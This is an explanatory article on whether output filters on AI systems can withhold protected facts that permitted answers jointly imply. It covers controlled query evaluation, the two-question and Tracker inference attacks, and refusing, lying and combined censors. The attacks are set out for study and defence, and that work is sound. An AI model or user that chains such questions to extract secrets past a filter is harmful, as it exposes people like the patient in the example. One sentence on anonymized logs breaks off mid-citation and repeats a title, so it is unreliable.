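# Whether output filters can block protected information that permitted AI answers imply

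## How a permitted answer can disclose a protected fact

An output filter checks an AI system's answers before anyone receives them. It compares each answer with a list of things the operator wants to withhold, then releases, blocks or alters the answer. Operators put these filters on assistants that handle private records and on general-purpose models that could help someone with weapons or malware. A filter can work as designed and still fail to keep a secret, because a reader can infer a protected fact from answers that don't state it.

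Database researchers were studying this problem decades before anyone filtered a chatbot. *Revisiting Controlled Query Evaluation in Description Logics* traces the idea of a censor to a 1983 paper by Sicherman and colleagues. A censor is the component that decides whether to release, refuse or alter each answer, so an output filter is a censor placed after a language model. The research that grew from this idea is called controlled query evaluation. Biskup and Weibert explain in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases* that its standard check is run on every query and tests whether the correct answer would enable the user to infer any of the secrets. Language-model safety work has mostly used a narrower check. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) observed in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that existing evaluations typically tested only whether a single response was permissible.

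### Ana and the clinic assistant

Suppose a clinic runs an assistant that answers questions about its patients, one of whom is Ana. Three statements matter:

- *h*: "Ana has condition H."
- *a*: "Ana takes drug D."
- *a→h*: "If Ana takes D, she has H."

The clinic forbids the assistant to disclose that Ana has H (h). It allows the assistant to say that she takes D (a), perhaps because a pharmacy needs medication lists. It also allows a→h, which is the general fact that doctors prescribe D only for H, applied to Ana. Someone asks what Ana takes and what D is for. The filter checks each answer, finds neither h nor a rewording of it, and releases both, so the person learns that Ana has H.

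A filter built this way is a direct-statement censor, which withholds only a protected statement and its plain rewordings. Ana's case is tiny, but the pattern is ordinary. Biskup and colleagues give the example of a bank where each account number is unique. A user asks for a client's account number, then for the balance of the account with that number, and so learns how much money the client has, although neither answer pairs the client with a balance.

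The same thing can happen with an assistant that remembers earlier conversations. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. In a later session, a public directory entry shows that the code denotes a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, the three records link the user to that programme on that date.

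### The terms, applied to Ana

The policy is the list of protected statements that a censor enforces. The clinic's policy has one entry, h. AIhub's *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies* uses a hospital example to show why entries must be written carefully. The hospital wants to hide which people are patients in a department. A rule that hid whether the department has any patients would be pointless, since everybody knows that hospitals admit people.

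The recipient is whoever receives the answers and may reason from them, in this example Ana's employer. Background knowledge is what the recipient knows before asking anything. If the employer has read the leaflet that comes with D, then a→h is background knowledge, and the answer a alone discloses h even if the filter withholds a→h.

What an answer discloses depends on what the recipient already knows. *Censors for Boolean Description Logic* (Studer and Werner, 2014) gives the example of a policeman who telephones a household of six about a speeding offence, having already seen the driver's hair colour in a photograph. If he learns which residents are blond, he can narrow down who was driving, while the same answer would be trivial to most callers.

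Studer and Werner write the whole situation down as three sets of statements: what the system holds, what the attacker knows at the outset, and the secrets. For Ana these are {a, h, a→h}, {a→h} and {h}. They then impose three conditions:

- everything the attacker believes at the outset follows from what the system holds;
- what the system holds is consistent;
- the attacker's initial knowledge does not imply any secret.

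The condition on initial knowledge excludes cases that no censor could prevent. An employer who already knew both a and a→h would know h before asking anything. The framework also assumes that the censor knows what the attacker initially knows, which is a strong assumption in practice. A real clinic can guess that an employer has read leaflets and public directories, but it won't know what Ana once told a colleague.

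A consequence relation is a rule that says which conclusions follow from which premises. In classical logic a conclusion follows when it is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. With two statements, each either true or false, there are only four situations to go through:

| a: Ana takes D | h: Ana has H | Compatible with a→h? | Compatible with a→h and a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes | yes |
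| true | false | no | no |
| false | true | yes | no |
| false | false | yes | no |

The implication alone leaves three situations open, and Ana lacks H in one of them. Adding the answer a leaves only the top row, where h is true. Saying that h follows from the two answers means only that h is true in every situation they leave open.

Other consequence relations support only tentative conclusions. If doctors occasionally prescribe D for something else, the employer knows only that patients on D normally have H. The employer may still reasonably conclude h, but might have to withdraw that conclusion on learning, say, that Ana takes D for migraines. Separate proofs address whether this kind of reasoning changes a censor's prospects of protecting information.

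A set of statements is closed under inference when it contains every statement that follows from its members. The set {a, a→h} is not closed, because h follows from it and is missing.

### Who draws the conclusion

People who discuss output filters often confuse two questions: whether the system's own answers include everything that can be inferred from them, and whether the recipient makes those inferences.

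Someone could defend the clinic's filter by arguing that a language model does not assert everything its answers imply. On this view, its outputs can be any set of sentences, so they can include a and a→h without including h. The filter can therefore remove h and leave the rest alone.

Every step of that defence is true, but it doesn't protect Ana. It establishes only that h will be absent from the transcript. Disclosure depends on whether the employer has a and a→h and reasons well enough to combine them, not on any property of the model. The database literature therefore states the problem from the recipient's side. In *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation*, Biskup and Bonatti (2002) say a policy specifies which users may not acquire what information, and they require the system to enforce it even when users reason from prior knowledge and earlier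 answers. Weibert (2008) likewise locates the danger in a user who combines the two.

Closure is useful here as a design requirement. If the clinic required the set of releasable answers to be closed under inference and to exclude h, it would have to withhold at least one of a and a→h, since any closed set containing both also contains h. A censor that blocks only direct statements does not meet this requirement, and a general proof shows that the problem extends well beyond this pair of sentences.

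The recipient need not even be a person. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026)

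## Proofs from classical logic that withholding only the secret fails

Ana's condition leaked because of a medical link between drug D and condition H. Even if the clinic found every such link and withheld one of the two facts it connects, a recipient who can ask freely could still learn h using a fact that has nothing to do with Ana.

### The two-question argument

Suppose the assistant truthfully answers every yes-or-no question except those equivalent to h. Two statements are equivalent when they are true in exactly the same situations. Assume the censor also refuses to say whether Ana is free of H, since the answer would reveal whether h is true.

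Now pick any fact q that is unrelated to h, in the sense that all four combinations of q and h being true or false are possible. "The clinic has a car park" will do. The recipient asks two questions:

1. Is q true?
2. If the answer was yes, is q→h true? If the answer was no, is ¬q→h true? (The sign ¬ means "not".)

The arrow in q→h has a weaker meaning than "if" usually has in English. In classical logic, q→h is false only when q is true and h is false. So "if the clinic has a car park, Ana has H" is true whenever Ana has H, whether or not the two are connected.

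Suppose the clinic has a car park. If Ana has H, the second answer is yes, and h follows from q and q→h. If Ana doesn't have H, the second answer is no, and the recipient learns that she doesn't have it because q→h can only be false when h is false. If there is no car park, the same reasoning works with ¬q in place of q, so two answers always reveal whether Ana has H.

The censor lets these questions through because none of them is equivalent to h. Each differs from h in some situation where Ana is healthy:

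- q is true and h is false if the clinic has a car park;
- q→h is true and h is false if it has none;
- ¬q→h is true and h is false if it has one.

None of them is equivalent to ¬h either. When q and h are both true, all three statements are true and ¬h is false.

The clinic could tighten the filter so that it also blocks any single answer from which h follows, such as "the clinic has a car park and Ana has H". If Ana does have H, the argument still holds. Each answer the recipient receives is consistent with her being healthy, so a filter that checks answers one at a time allows both, even though together they rule out her being healthy.

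In a second form of the argument, the recipient chooses both questions in advance: "Is h or q true?" and "Is h or not q true?"

| q | h | h or q | h or not q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | true |

The two statements are both true only when h is true, so answering yes to both discloses h. This form also works when the system has no information about q, because a database that contains h can still confirm "h or q". The first form cannot continue if the answer to its opening question is "unknown".

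Denning, Denning and Schwartz described a numerical version of the same trick in *The Tracker* (1979). It works on databases that report counts and sums for groups of people but refuse to answer about groups that are too small. In one example, a database of 12 university employees answers only about groups of 2 to 10. The questioner wants Dodd's salary and knows that she is a female computer science professor. She is the only one, so a direct query fails. The questioner instead asks for the total salary of everyone who is a female computer science professor or a man, which is $119,000, and then of everyone who is a female computer science professor or not a man, which is $90,000. Dodd is in both groups and everyone else is in exactly one, so adding the two totals counts her salary twice and everyone else's once. Subtracting the total payroll of $194,000, which the questioner can get from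 two more permitted queries, leaves her salary of $15,000.

"Is a man" corresponds to q here. Denning and colleagues found that almost all databases have such a padding group and that a single one works for every refused query. They concluded that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics and still not secure the records.

### What the argument assumes

The argument needs truthful answers, a system that accepts compound questions, and a recipient who can do the deduction.

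Allowing the censor to lie helps, but lying only about h does not protect it. Suppose the assistant denies h and confirms both q and q→h. These answers contradict each other, so the recipient knows that at least one is false. Studer and Werner call a censor credible if its answers never contradict each other. They show that a censor with at least one secret must be credible to succeed, because in classical logic everything, including h, follows from a contradiction. The assistant would therefore also have to lie about q or q→h, though neither is secret.

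Restricting the questions is a simpler way to defeat the argument. Werner (2015), in *Controlled Query Evaluation in General Semantics with Incomplete Information*, separates base formulas, which state single facts, from compound formulas built out of them. If the assistant answers only questions about base formulas, the recipient can ask about q but not about q→h. If the single facts are also independent and the recipient has no background knowledge, withholding h is enough, because any answers about the other facts are compatible with h being true and with h being false. Under the same two assumptions, the clinic could also allow compound questions, as long as it refused every one that mentioned h.

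*Efficient Inference Control for Open Relational Queries* (Biskup, Hartmann and colleagues, 2010) uses such restrictions to reduce inference control, which is computationally demanding, to efficient access control. Earlier work had developed the method for closed queries, which ask for a yes or no, and the paper extends it to open queries, which ask for values. This is good evidence that plain filtering can suffice in a suitably limited system, but the result doesn't generalise. *An Effective and Efficient Inference Control System for Relational Database Queries* (Lochner, 2011) states that access control is in general not sufficient, because users can reason.

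Background knowledge can expose the secret even when the system accepts only simple questions, as with the employer who had read the leaflet for drug D. Werner warns that atomic languages can cause problems once additional knowledge is involved. Cuenca Grau, Kharlamov and colleagues (2015), in *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies*, consider users who can join facts with "and" but cannot ask whether an implication holds, and who know the system's general rules. In one example from a social network, the policy hides John's list of friends, and a rule makes friendship symmetric. If the censor hides only John's list, a user can find John on Bob's list and conclude that Bob is on John's.

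A general-purpose chatbot is very far from the restricted case because it takes compound questions in ordinary language and its operator has little idea what its users already know.

The remaining assumption, about the recipient's reasoning, is the easiest to grant because the two-question argument takes only one step, from q and q→h to h. Logicians who study changes of belief usually model a perfect reasoner, who believes everything that follows from their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes this as clearly unrealistic, and real people do miss long chains of inference. But it would be odd to base a privacy guarantee on every recipient missing a single step.

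### What the censor has to withhold instead

If withholding h isn't enough, how much has to go? It is possible to count the answer exactly in a small case.

Suppose a and h are the only atoms and both are true. The atoms allow four situations, which logicians call possible worlds. Statements that are true in the same worlds are equivalent and count as one here. A true statement must hold in the actual world and may or may not hold in each of the other three, so there are 2³ = 8 true statements.

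Call a set of these statements safe if h does not follow from it. A largest safe set is one to which the censor could not add any further true statement without disclosing h. There are two of them, and each keeps four statements:

| True statement | Set that contains a | Set that contains "a if and only if h" |
|---|---|---|
| a or not a | kept | kept |
| if h, then a | kept | kept |
| a | kept | withheld |
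| a or h | kept | withheld |
| if a, then h | withheld | kept |
| a if and only if h | withheld | kept |
| h | withheld | withheld |
| a and h | withheld | withheld |

The bottom two statements must be withheld because each implies h by itself. The top two are safe to release because they are true in every world where h is false, so releasing them never rules out such a world.

That leaves the four in the middle. Each of a and "a or h" discloses h when combined with either "if a, then h" or "a if and only if h". For example, "a or h" and "if a, then h" imply h by the second form of the two-question argument, with a in place of q. The censor can therefore keep the first pair or the second pair, but not one statement from each.

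Equivalently, the censor picks one world in which h is false and releases only what is true both there and in reality. Picking the world where Ana takes D without having H gives the set that contains a, and picking the world where she neither takes D nor has H gives the other set. Everything released is true in the chosen world, so the recipient can never rule that world out and cannot deduce h.

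However many atoms there are, exactly half of the true statements are also true in the chosen world, so a largest safe set always keeps half of them. With three atoms, there are 128 true statements up to equivalence and four largest safe sets of 64 each. Most of the withheld statements are contrived combinations that nobody would ask about. If the censor picks the world that differs from reality only in h, it can release every atomic fact except h, which is why answering only atomic questions works when the recipient knows nothing beforehand.

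Background knowledge may leave the censor no choice about what to withhold. An employer who has read the leaflet knows that Ana can't be taking D without having H, so only the set without a is still safe. A pharmacy that relies on the assistant for medication lists then doesn't get its answer.

In other systems there is only one largest safe set. Cuenca Grau and colleagues call a censor optimal if it is safe and no other safe censor releases everything it does and more. They prove that the optimal censor is unique for a restricted class of rules, in which each rule has a single condition and the conditions have a tree-like structure. Intuitively, if no rule combines two facts, a secret can only follow from facts that each disclose it on their own, so there is never a choice about which fact in a pair to withhold.

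Policies with several entries can force a censor to withhold statements that look unrelated to any of them. Studer and Werner describe a database that stores only atomic facts. It records that x is true and y is false, and it has nothing on z. The secrets are "x" and "not y". The censor has already confirmed two implications, z→x and y→z, neither of which is secret. Someone then asks about z:

- "Yes" discloses x, because of z→x.
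- "No" discloses not y, because of y→z.
- "Unknown" discloses both. A database with no entry for z can only support z→x by containing x, and it can only support y→z by containing not y.

The censor has to refuse even though the policy does not list z, and the refusal may itself reveal information to someone who knows how the censor works.

### Remainders

Logicians described these largest safe sets in the 1980s while studying what someone should go on believing after giving up a belief. *On the logic of theory change* (1985), by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, sets out the standard theory of contraction, which is the removal of a belief. Deleting a sentence h isn't enough, since the remaining beliefs may still imply it, so the theory looks at the largest subsets of the original beliefs that do not imply h, called remainders. If the original beliefs are the eight true statements about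 Ana, the remainders are the two largest safe sets in the table.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an even smaller example, which resembles a system with a fixed stock of answers. In terms of Ana, the stock is "h", "h and a", "h or a" and "h if and only if a". Deleting "h" leaves "h and a", which implies it. Deleting "h and a" as well leaves "h or a" and "h if and only if a", which together imply "h". So each remainder contains just one of those two statements.

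Belief theorists have also studied which remainder to keep. Maxichoice contraction keeps a single remainder, which loses the least information. Full meet contraction keeps only what all the remainders share. *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction* (2014) notes that there is only one full meet contraction but usually more than one maxichoice contraction. For Ana, full meet leaves the top two rows of the table, a tautology and "if h, then a". With three atoms, it leaves 8 statements out of 128.

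Arló-Costa (2006) reports that neither single remainders nor their intersection is acceptable as an account of belief, because single remainders keep too much and the intersection keeps too little. Someone who gave up h by keeping a single remainder and then came to believe ¬h would have an opinion on every question. That is absurd for a believer but not a problem for a censor, whose job is to release as much as it safely can. The clinic should worry instead that a single remainder leaves only one world in which Ana is healthy. If she takes D for no known reason in that world, most employers will dismiss it, and separate proofs are needed to establish whether the argument carries over to such tentative reasoning. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) shares only what every optimal censor would allow, which keeps more such worlds open and avoids an arbitrary choice.

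Alchourrón and his co-authors recommended a middle course, in which a selection function picks the best remainders and the believer keeps what they have in common. Which remainders are best depends on the purpose. Gärdenfors proposed that people should give up single facts before natural laws, because laws explain more. His proposal would favour the clinic keeping "if Ana takes D, she has H", as an instance of a general medical fact, and withholding that she takes D. A pharmacy would want the opposite. Logic rules out keeping both statements but doesn't determine which one to withhold.

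The theory also implies that if the secret gets out some other way, whatever was withheld to protect it can be inferred too. Under a much-debated principle called recovery, someone who gives up a belief and later regains it also regains all their original beliefs. Recovery holds for contraction on sets closed under inference, including both sets in the table. Suppose the clinic withholds a to protect h, and a colleague later tells the employer that Ana has H. The employer already has "if h, then a" from the assistant, so they now also know which drug she takes.

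## Censors that test what the answers jointly imply

To protect h, the clinic must also withhold other true statements, and it must choose them while questions are still coming in. Controlled query evaluation chooses them by recording the answers a recipient has already received and testing each new answer together with that record. This makes the censor inference-aware, unlike the clinic's original filter, which tested each answer separately.

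### The log-and-test algorithm

In their 1983 paper, Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet studied censors that protect secrets by refusing to answer. Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Foundations of secure deductive databases*, developed dialogues in which the database may lie instead. Joachim Biskup and his co-authors later put both methods into a common framework, which has a short loop at its core. Biskup, Seiler and Weibert, in *Controlled Query Evaluation and Inference-free View Updates*, write it out for a lying censor, and a refusing censor follows the same steps:

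1. Open a log for the recipient and enter the background knowledge that the clinic assumes they have.
2. When a question arrives, find the true answer.
3. Test whether the log and that answer together imply a protected statement.
4. If they don't, release the answer and add it to the log. If they do, refuse or lie.

A lie goes into the log as if it were true, because the log tracks what the recipient believes. A refusal adds nothing.

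Suppose the recipient starts with no background knowledge and asks whether Ana takes D. The answer, a, doesn't imply h, so the censor releases it. The recipient then asks about a→h. The log now contains a, which together with a→h implies h, so the censor blocks the answer. The two-question argument fails for the same reason. The censor confirms that the clinic has a car park (q) and then blocks q→h.

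If the recipient asks in the opposite order, the censor confirms a→h and blocks a. A pharmacist who first asks what D is for can then no longer find out whether Ana takes it. The censor releases any answer that is still safe when the question comes, regardless of how useful it is, so the order of the questions determines which of the largest safe sets it draws from.

### What a recipient can learn from a refusal

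Refusing whenever the true answer fails the test doesn't protect that answer if the recipient knows how the censor works. Suppose someone asks whether Ana has H. If she doesn't, the censor answers "no", because that answer is harmless. It refuses only if she does, so the recipient can infer from a refusal that she has H.

*Glomarization FAQ* gives an everyday example. A person who never lies tells the police that they haven't killed anyone, robbed a bank or sold drugs, but declines to say whether they have urinated in public. The police correctly infer from the refusal that the person has.

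The remedy is to decide whether to refuse without using the true answer. Before answering, the censor tests both "yes" and "no" against the log, and it refuses if either would disclose a protected statement. The recipient could have predicted the refusal from the log and the policy alone, so they learn nothing about Ana from it. But the clinic must now refuse the question about H for every patient the policy covers, including healthy ones. If the employer has read the leaflet for D, the censor must also refuse to say whether Ana takes D, even if she doesn't.

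Real records have gaps, which gives the censor a third possible answer, "unknown". Biskup and Weibert worked out when a refusing censor should use it, assuming that the user knows both the policy and the algorithm:

| Answers that would disclose a secret | Record says yes | Record says no | Record is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| both "yes" and "no" | refuse | refuse | refuse (extra) |
| only "yes" | refuse | "no" | refuse (extra) |
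| only "no" | "yes" | refuse | refuse (extra) |
| neither | "yes" | "no" | "unknown" |

The refusals marked "extra" are there only to stop recipients from working out why the censor refused. Biskup and Weibert prove that a safe censor of this kind needs at least three of them.

Their example is a job applicant. The policy protects "has AIDS" and "has cancer", and the employer knows that anyone recorded as ill has AIDS, cancer or influenza. Suppose the record says that the applicant is ill, has cancer and doesn't have AIDS, and has nothing on influenza. The employer asks three questions:

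- Is the applicant ill? The censor says yes, since three diseases remain possible.
- Does the applicant have AIDS? The censor says no, which leaves cancer and influenza.
- Does the applicant have influenza? A "no" would leave only cancer, so the third row of the table applies and the censor refuses.

The censor refused the last question even though influenza isn't on the policy and the correct answer was "unknown". If it had a rule of answering "unknown" in such cases, it would refuse only when the correct answer was "no", and a refusal would then disclose the cancer.

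Gaps in the records also let the censor answer more questions. If only "yes" would disclose a secret, the censor can truthfully answer "no" for healthy patients, because a refusal could still mean that the record is blank. But if the clinic rarely leaves records blank, an employer who receives a refusal can reasonably conclude that Ana probably has H, even though they can't be certain.

### Lying

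A lying censor never refuses. When the true answer would disclose a secret, it gives the opposite answer.

In the clinic, the censor confirms that Ana takes D and then answers "no" to a→h, which amounts to claiming that Ana takes D and doesn't have H. If the questions come in the other order, the censor confirms a→h and then denies that Ana takes D, and a pharmacist might act on that denial. Biskup and Weibert give this kind of case as a reason to prefer refusal, since doctors and nurses need reliable information to choose the right medication.

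A recipient who knows the algorithm still can't detect the lie. The censor returns "no" to the question of whether Ana has H regardless of the truth, so the answer carries no information. For the same reason, a truthful "no" about a healthy patient is also uninformative.

A censor that lies can be left with no safe answer when the policy has several entries. Suppose the policy also lists k, "Ana has condition K", and Ana has both conditions. Someone asks whether she has H or K. A "yes" implies neither h nor k, so a censor that tests the entries separately releases it. If the recipient then asks whether she has H, "yes" discloses h, and "no" discloses k because the recipient already knows that at least one of them is true. Biskup and colleagues call this a "hopeless situation". A recipient can cause it without asking about either condition directly, as in the earlier example where every answer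 about z disclosed a secret.

A lying censor therefore has to act before it gets into this position. It also protects "h or k", and in general it protects the statement that at least one entry on the policy is true (the disjunction of all the entries). If asked whether Ana has H or K, it answers that she has neither.

A policy's disjunction gets harder to hide as the policy gets longer. A hospital that protected every diagnosis would have to persuade people that its patients have nothing wrong with them. If the clinic wants to hide *whether* Ana has H, so that the policy lists both h and ¬h, the disjunction is "h or not h", a tautology that no lie can hide. Studer and Werner think this is likely to happen in practice and consider it an undesirable restriction on what a policy can contain.

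### Combining the two

*Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005) describes a censor that lies when it can do so safely and refuses only when every possible answer would disclose a secret. Unlike a censor that only lies, it doesn't have to protect the disjunction of the secrets, because it can refuse when no answer is safe. Its refusals also reveal nothing, since it would have refused whatever the truth was.

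The table compares the three methods when the policy lists h and k, Ana takes D and has both conditions, and the recipient starts with no background knowledge. The recipient asks the questions from top to bottom.

| Question | Refusing | Lying | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Ana have H or K? | "yes" | "no" (a lie) | "yes" |
| Does she take D? | "yes" | "yes" | "yes" |
| If she takes D, does she have H? | refuses | "no" (a lie) | refuses |

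On the last question, the combined censor can't confirm a→h, because the recipient would infer that Ana has H. It can't deny a→h either, because the recipient would infer that Ana doesn't have H and must have K.

Here the combined censor does as well as the refusing one and gives no false answers. In other cases it gives more true answers. For example, if the policy protects "Ben has H" and Ben is healthy, the refusing censor refuses to say whether he has H, while the combined censor truthfully answers "no". But a recipient who knows how the combined censor works can't rely on these extra answers. With the same log, it answers a question that the refusing censor would refuse only when exactly one of the two possible answers is harmful, and it then gives the harmless one whether or not it is true.

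When the policy has only one entry, h, the combined censor never refuses. If "yes" and "no" both implied h, then h would already follow from the log. So for the clinic's original policy, combining the methods is the same as lying.

### Properties that a censor cannot have together

Each of these methods gives something up, and it is possible to prove that some such sacrifice is unavoidable. Studer and Werner define several properties that a good censor might have:

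- An *effective* censor keeps every secret.
- A *truthful* censor may refuse but never lies.
- A *minimally invasive* censor departs from the true answer only when that answer would leak a secret.
- A *repudiating* censor always leaves room for denial, because some other database in which no secret is true would have led to the same replies.

A truthful censor cannot be effective, minimally invasive and repudiating all at once. One question is enough to prove this. Suppose the database contains h, the policy protects h, and someone asks about h. A truthful and effective censor must refuse. If it is also repudiating, it must also refuse for some database that doesn't contain h. But the true answer for that database is harmless, so a minimally invasive censor would give it.

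A minimally invasive censor refuses only when the true answer is harmful, so recipients can infer from a refusal that the true answer would have been harmful. A repudiating censor prevents this inference by also withholding some harmless answers. Studer and Werner give an algorithm for each kind and show that no truthful censor can be both minimally invasive and repudiating.

A second result is that a censor that never refuses cannot be both effective and minimally invasive if the database stores only single facts. The questions about H and K prove this, provided the recipient knows what kind of database it is. A minimally invasive censor has to confirm "h or k", and after that both "yes" and "no" to h disclose a secret. "Unknown" does too, because a database of single facts can support "h or k" only by containing one of them, so if it doesn't contain h, it must contain k. Protecting the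 disjunction prevents this, but the censor is then no longer minimally invasive, because it lies about a statement that would have disclosed neither secret.

The result depends on how the system stores information. Studer and Werner use a richer logic in which a knowledge base can contain "h or k" as an entry of its own. A recipient can then be told "yes" to "h or k" and "unknown" to both h and k without being able to infer either one. For this logic, they construct a lying censor that is effective, credible, minimally invasive and repudiating, and conclude that combining lying with refusal is unnecessary.

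A chatbot is closer to this richer setting than to a table of single facts. A language model's training data might well include the fact that someone has one of two conditions, but not which one, so a false "I don't know" is often logically safe. If operators censored answers this way, though, users could no longer tell real ignorance from censorship.

### Optimal censors and skeptical answering

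With the log, the outcome depends on the arbitrary order of the questions. The system can instead work out in advance what is safe to release. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* starts from all the statements of a certain simple form that the system's data and rules imply. A censor is any subset of these statements that still complies with the policy after the recipient applies the rules. Optimal censors release as much as they safely can, and for Ana they are the two largest safe sets.

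Skeptical answering avoids choosing between optimal censors by withholding any answer that at least one of them hides, as AIhub explains. Of the eight true statements about Ana, this leaves the two that full meet contraction keeps, "a or not a" and "if h, then a". Neither a nor a→h is among them, so the pharmacy never gets its medication list.

In return, the system gives everyone the same replies, regardless of the order in which questions are asked. Two recipients can't infer protected information by pooling their answers, because everything the system releases belongs to a single safe set.

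### Indistinguishability

So far a censor has counted as safe if its answers don't imply h, but a recipient can also learn from refusals. Biskup and colleagues define confidentiality by a stronger test. For each protected statement, there must be another database in which that statement is false, which fits the recipient's background knowledge and would have led to exactly the same replies. The recipient then can't tell which database they are dealing with, even if they know the censor's algorithm. A censor that refuses only when h is true fails this test, because no database in which h is false leads to a refusal.

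Skeptical answering can fail this test too. Suppose the employer knows that the clinic's records are complete. If Ana were healthy, the system would have nothing to protect and would answer every question, so its silence about D discloses h. If the records might have gaps, the employer can't draw this conclusion, because a database that contained only "if h, then a" would have led to the same replies without implying h.

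In this example, the released answers make up a harmless database. Biskup and Weibert use the same idea to prove that their refusing censor is safe. They collect every sentence that went into the log and show that a database containing only those sentences would have led to the same replies.

The method breaks down if the system releases something that no harmless database could contain. *Epistemic Dependencies* describes a policy under which nobody may learn both a person's name and their date of birth. Suppose a database holds both for one person. Some optimal censors release the name and the others release the date. Skeptical answering withholds both facts, but it confirms "the name is Ann or the date is 1 May", because either fact implies that statement and every optimal censor releases one of them. Databases of this kind store only definite facts, so one that supports the statement must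 contain the name or the date. If it contained only one, the system would have confirmed it, since the policy protects only the combination. The recipient can therefore infer that the database contains both.

The paper proves that skeptical answering passes the test for questions that join facts with "and", but not for questions that also use "or". Its remedy is to answer only from the statements that all the optimal censors have in common. Neither the name nor the date is among them, so the system no longer confirms the "or" statement. This version passes the test for both kinds of question but releases less information than skeptical answering.

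The definition by Biskup and colleagues allows a different alternative database for each secret. In the earlier table, the combined censor confirms that Ana has H or K. Each secret still passes the test, because the answers fit one database in which she doesn't have H and another in which she doesn't have K. But the employer knows that she has at least one of two serious conditions. To prevent this, the clinic has to add "h or k" to the policy or require a single alternative database in which every secret is false.

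The definition also concerns only what the recipient can rule out. Biskup and Tadros (2010), in *Policy-Based Secrecy in the Runs & Systems Framework and Controlled Query Evaluation*, describe this as a possibilistic property, meaning that the attacker must consider some harmless state of affairs possible, however unlikely. Recipients who accept likely conclusions need separate treatment.

### How much computation the test takes

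Step 3 of the algorithm tests whether one set of statements implies another, which can be very hard to determine. Biskup and Weibert assume that a computer can always decide this. They acknowledge that the assumption is false for full first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". There, a program can eventually confirm any implication that holds, but it may run forever when the implication doesn't hold. Later work on relational databases restricted the policies and questions to a part of the logic where the test always finishes.

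A check that is guaranteed to finish can still be slow. Bonatti and colleagues proved that answering securely is NP-complete when the database can return only yes or no, so no known method is fast in every case.

For skeptical answering, the difficulty depends on the form of the policy. *Epistemic Dependencies* writes policies as rules that say "if the recipient knows this, they must also know that". In one example, a company shares data about its users' activities with an advertiser. The advertiser may learn what a named user did only if it also knows that the user has consented and is a citizen of a country where the law permits such sharing. The company can still reveal that somebody did a certain thing, because this names no one. The rule about names and dates of birth has the same form, but its second half can never be satisfied, so it is a plain prohibition.

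The paper measures how the work grows with the amount of data when the policy and the question are fixed. For policies of this kind in general, the problem is coNP-complete. A single optimal censor that leaves out an answer is enough to show that the system must withhold it, but showing that the system may release it requires establishing that no optimal censor leaves it out. There can be an enormous number of censors to rule out. For example, if the database holds a name and a date of birth for each of 100 people, a censor can hide either one for each person, which gives at least 2¹⁰⁰ optimal censors.

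If the policy is acyclic, meaning roughly that its rules don't feed back into one another, the system can rewrite each question into an ordinary database query that takes the policy into account, without ever examining the censors. "Is this person's name Ann?" becomes "Does the database give Ann as this person's name and contain no date of birth for them?" Databases answer such queries very efficiently, and these queries are enough to enforce the prohibition on names and dates. These results apply to DL-Lite, a simple rule language that can express, for instance, that every inpatient is a patient. They don't extend to free text.

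### What the censor has to assume about the recipient

Every log begins with a guess about what the user already knows. Biskup and Tadros divide the work of setting up a censor among three administrators. One states the constraints on the database, one lists the secrets, and one describes the user's prior knowledge. They label their symbol for this knowledge with both the system and the user, to make clear that it stands for what the system supposes the user to know.

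If the clinic underestimates what a recipient already knows, the proofs hold only for a recipient who knows less than the real one. With an empty log, the censor would release *a* to the employer who has read the leaflet, and the release would pass the censor's own test.

Guessing too much also makes the censor refuse more questions. If the clinic enters the leaflet in everyone's log, a refusing censor can no longer tell anyone whether Ana takes D. Entering something false is worse. Biskup and Weibert note that when the log contradicts the data, adding the correct answer makes the log inconsistent. An inconsistent log implies every secret, so the censor refuses every question about the conflicting facts.

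The log must also cover everything the recipient learns from using the system, including by changing its data. Suppose the database has to satisfy "x or y", and a user asks it to make x true. If it reports that it has changed x from false to true, the user can infer that y was already true. A rejected change can also reveal information. If x and y can't both be true and the system refuses to make x true, then y must be true. Biskup and colleagues extend the lying censor to handle such requests. To protect a secret, their algorithm sometimes reports that an update succeeded when it has left the database unchanged. An assistant that books appointments or edits records would need a similar safeguard.

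Keeping a separate log for each user assumes that users don't combine their answers. Biskup and Tadros treat each of several users as if they were the only one. If one colleague asks what Ana takes and another asks what D is for, each log is safe by itself, but the two can work out h by sharing their answers. One person with two accounts can do the same.

A better algorithm cannot remove the need for these assumptions. For any true statement φ that could have been false if Ana were healthy, somebody might already know "if φ, then Ana has H". That knowledge alone doesn't imply h, but h follows once the censor confirms φ. φ could be "Ana takes D" or even "the clinic has a car park". The only answers that are safe whatever the recipient knows are those that would have to be true if Ana were healthy. For Ana, those are the same two statements that skeptical answering releases, and neither would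 help a pharmacist.

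## Proofs about cautious inference

In the proofs so far, a secret counts as safe unless the answers imply it with certainty. Ana's employer probably won't require certainty, and may conclude that she has H because most people who take D do. Under the standard rules for tentative reasoning, such conclusions can combine into a secret just as q and q→h do.

### Two meanings of "cautious"

Logicians use "cautious" in two senses. Cautious monotonicity is the rule that learning something you already expected shouldn't make you give up an earlier conclusion. When information has several admissible readings, cautious inference, which many authors call skeptical inference, means accepting only what holds in all of them, whereas credulous inference means accepting anything that holds in at least one.

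The skeptical answering described on AIhub applies the second idea to the system, which releases only what every optimal censor would disclose. Recipients can be skeptical too, but that doesn't guarantee that they obey cautious monotonicity, as an example from default logic will show.

### The rules of a cumulative relation

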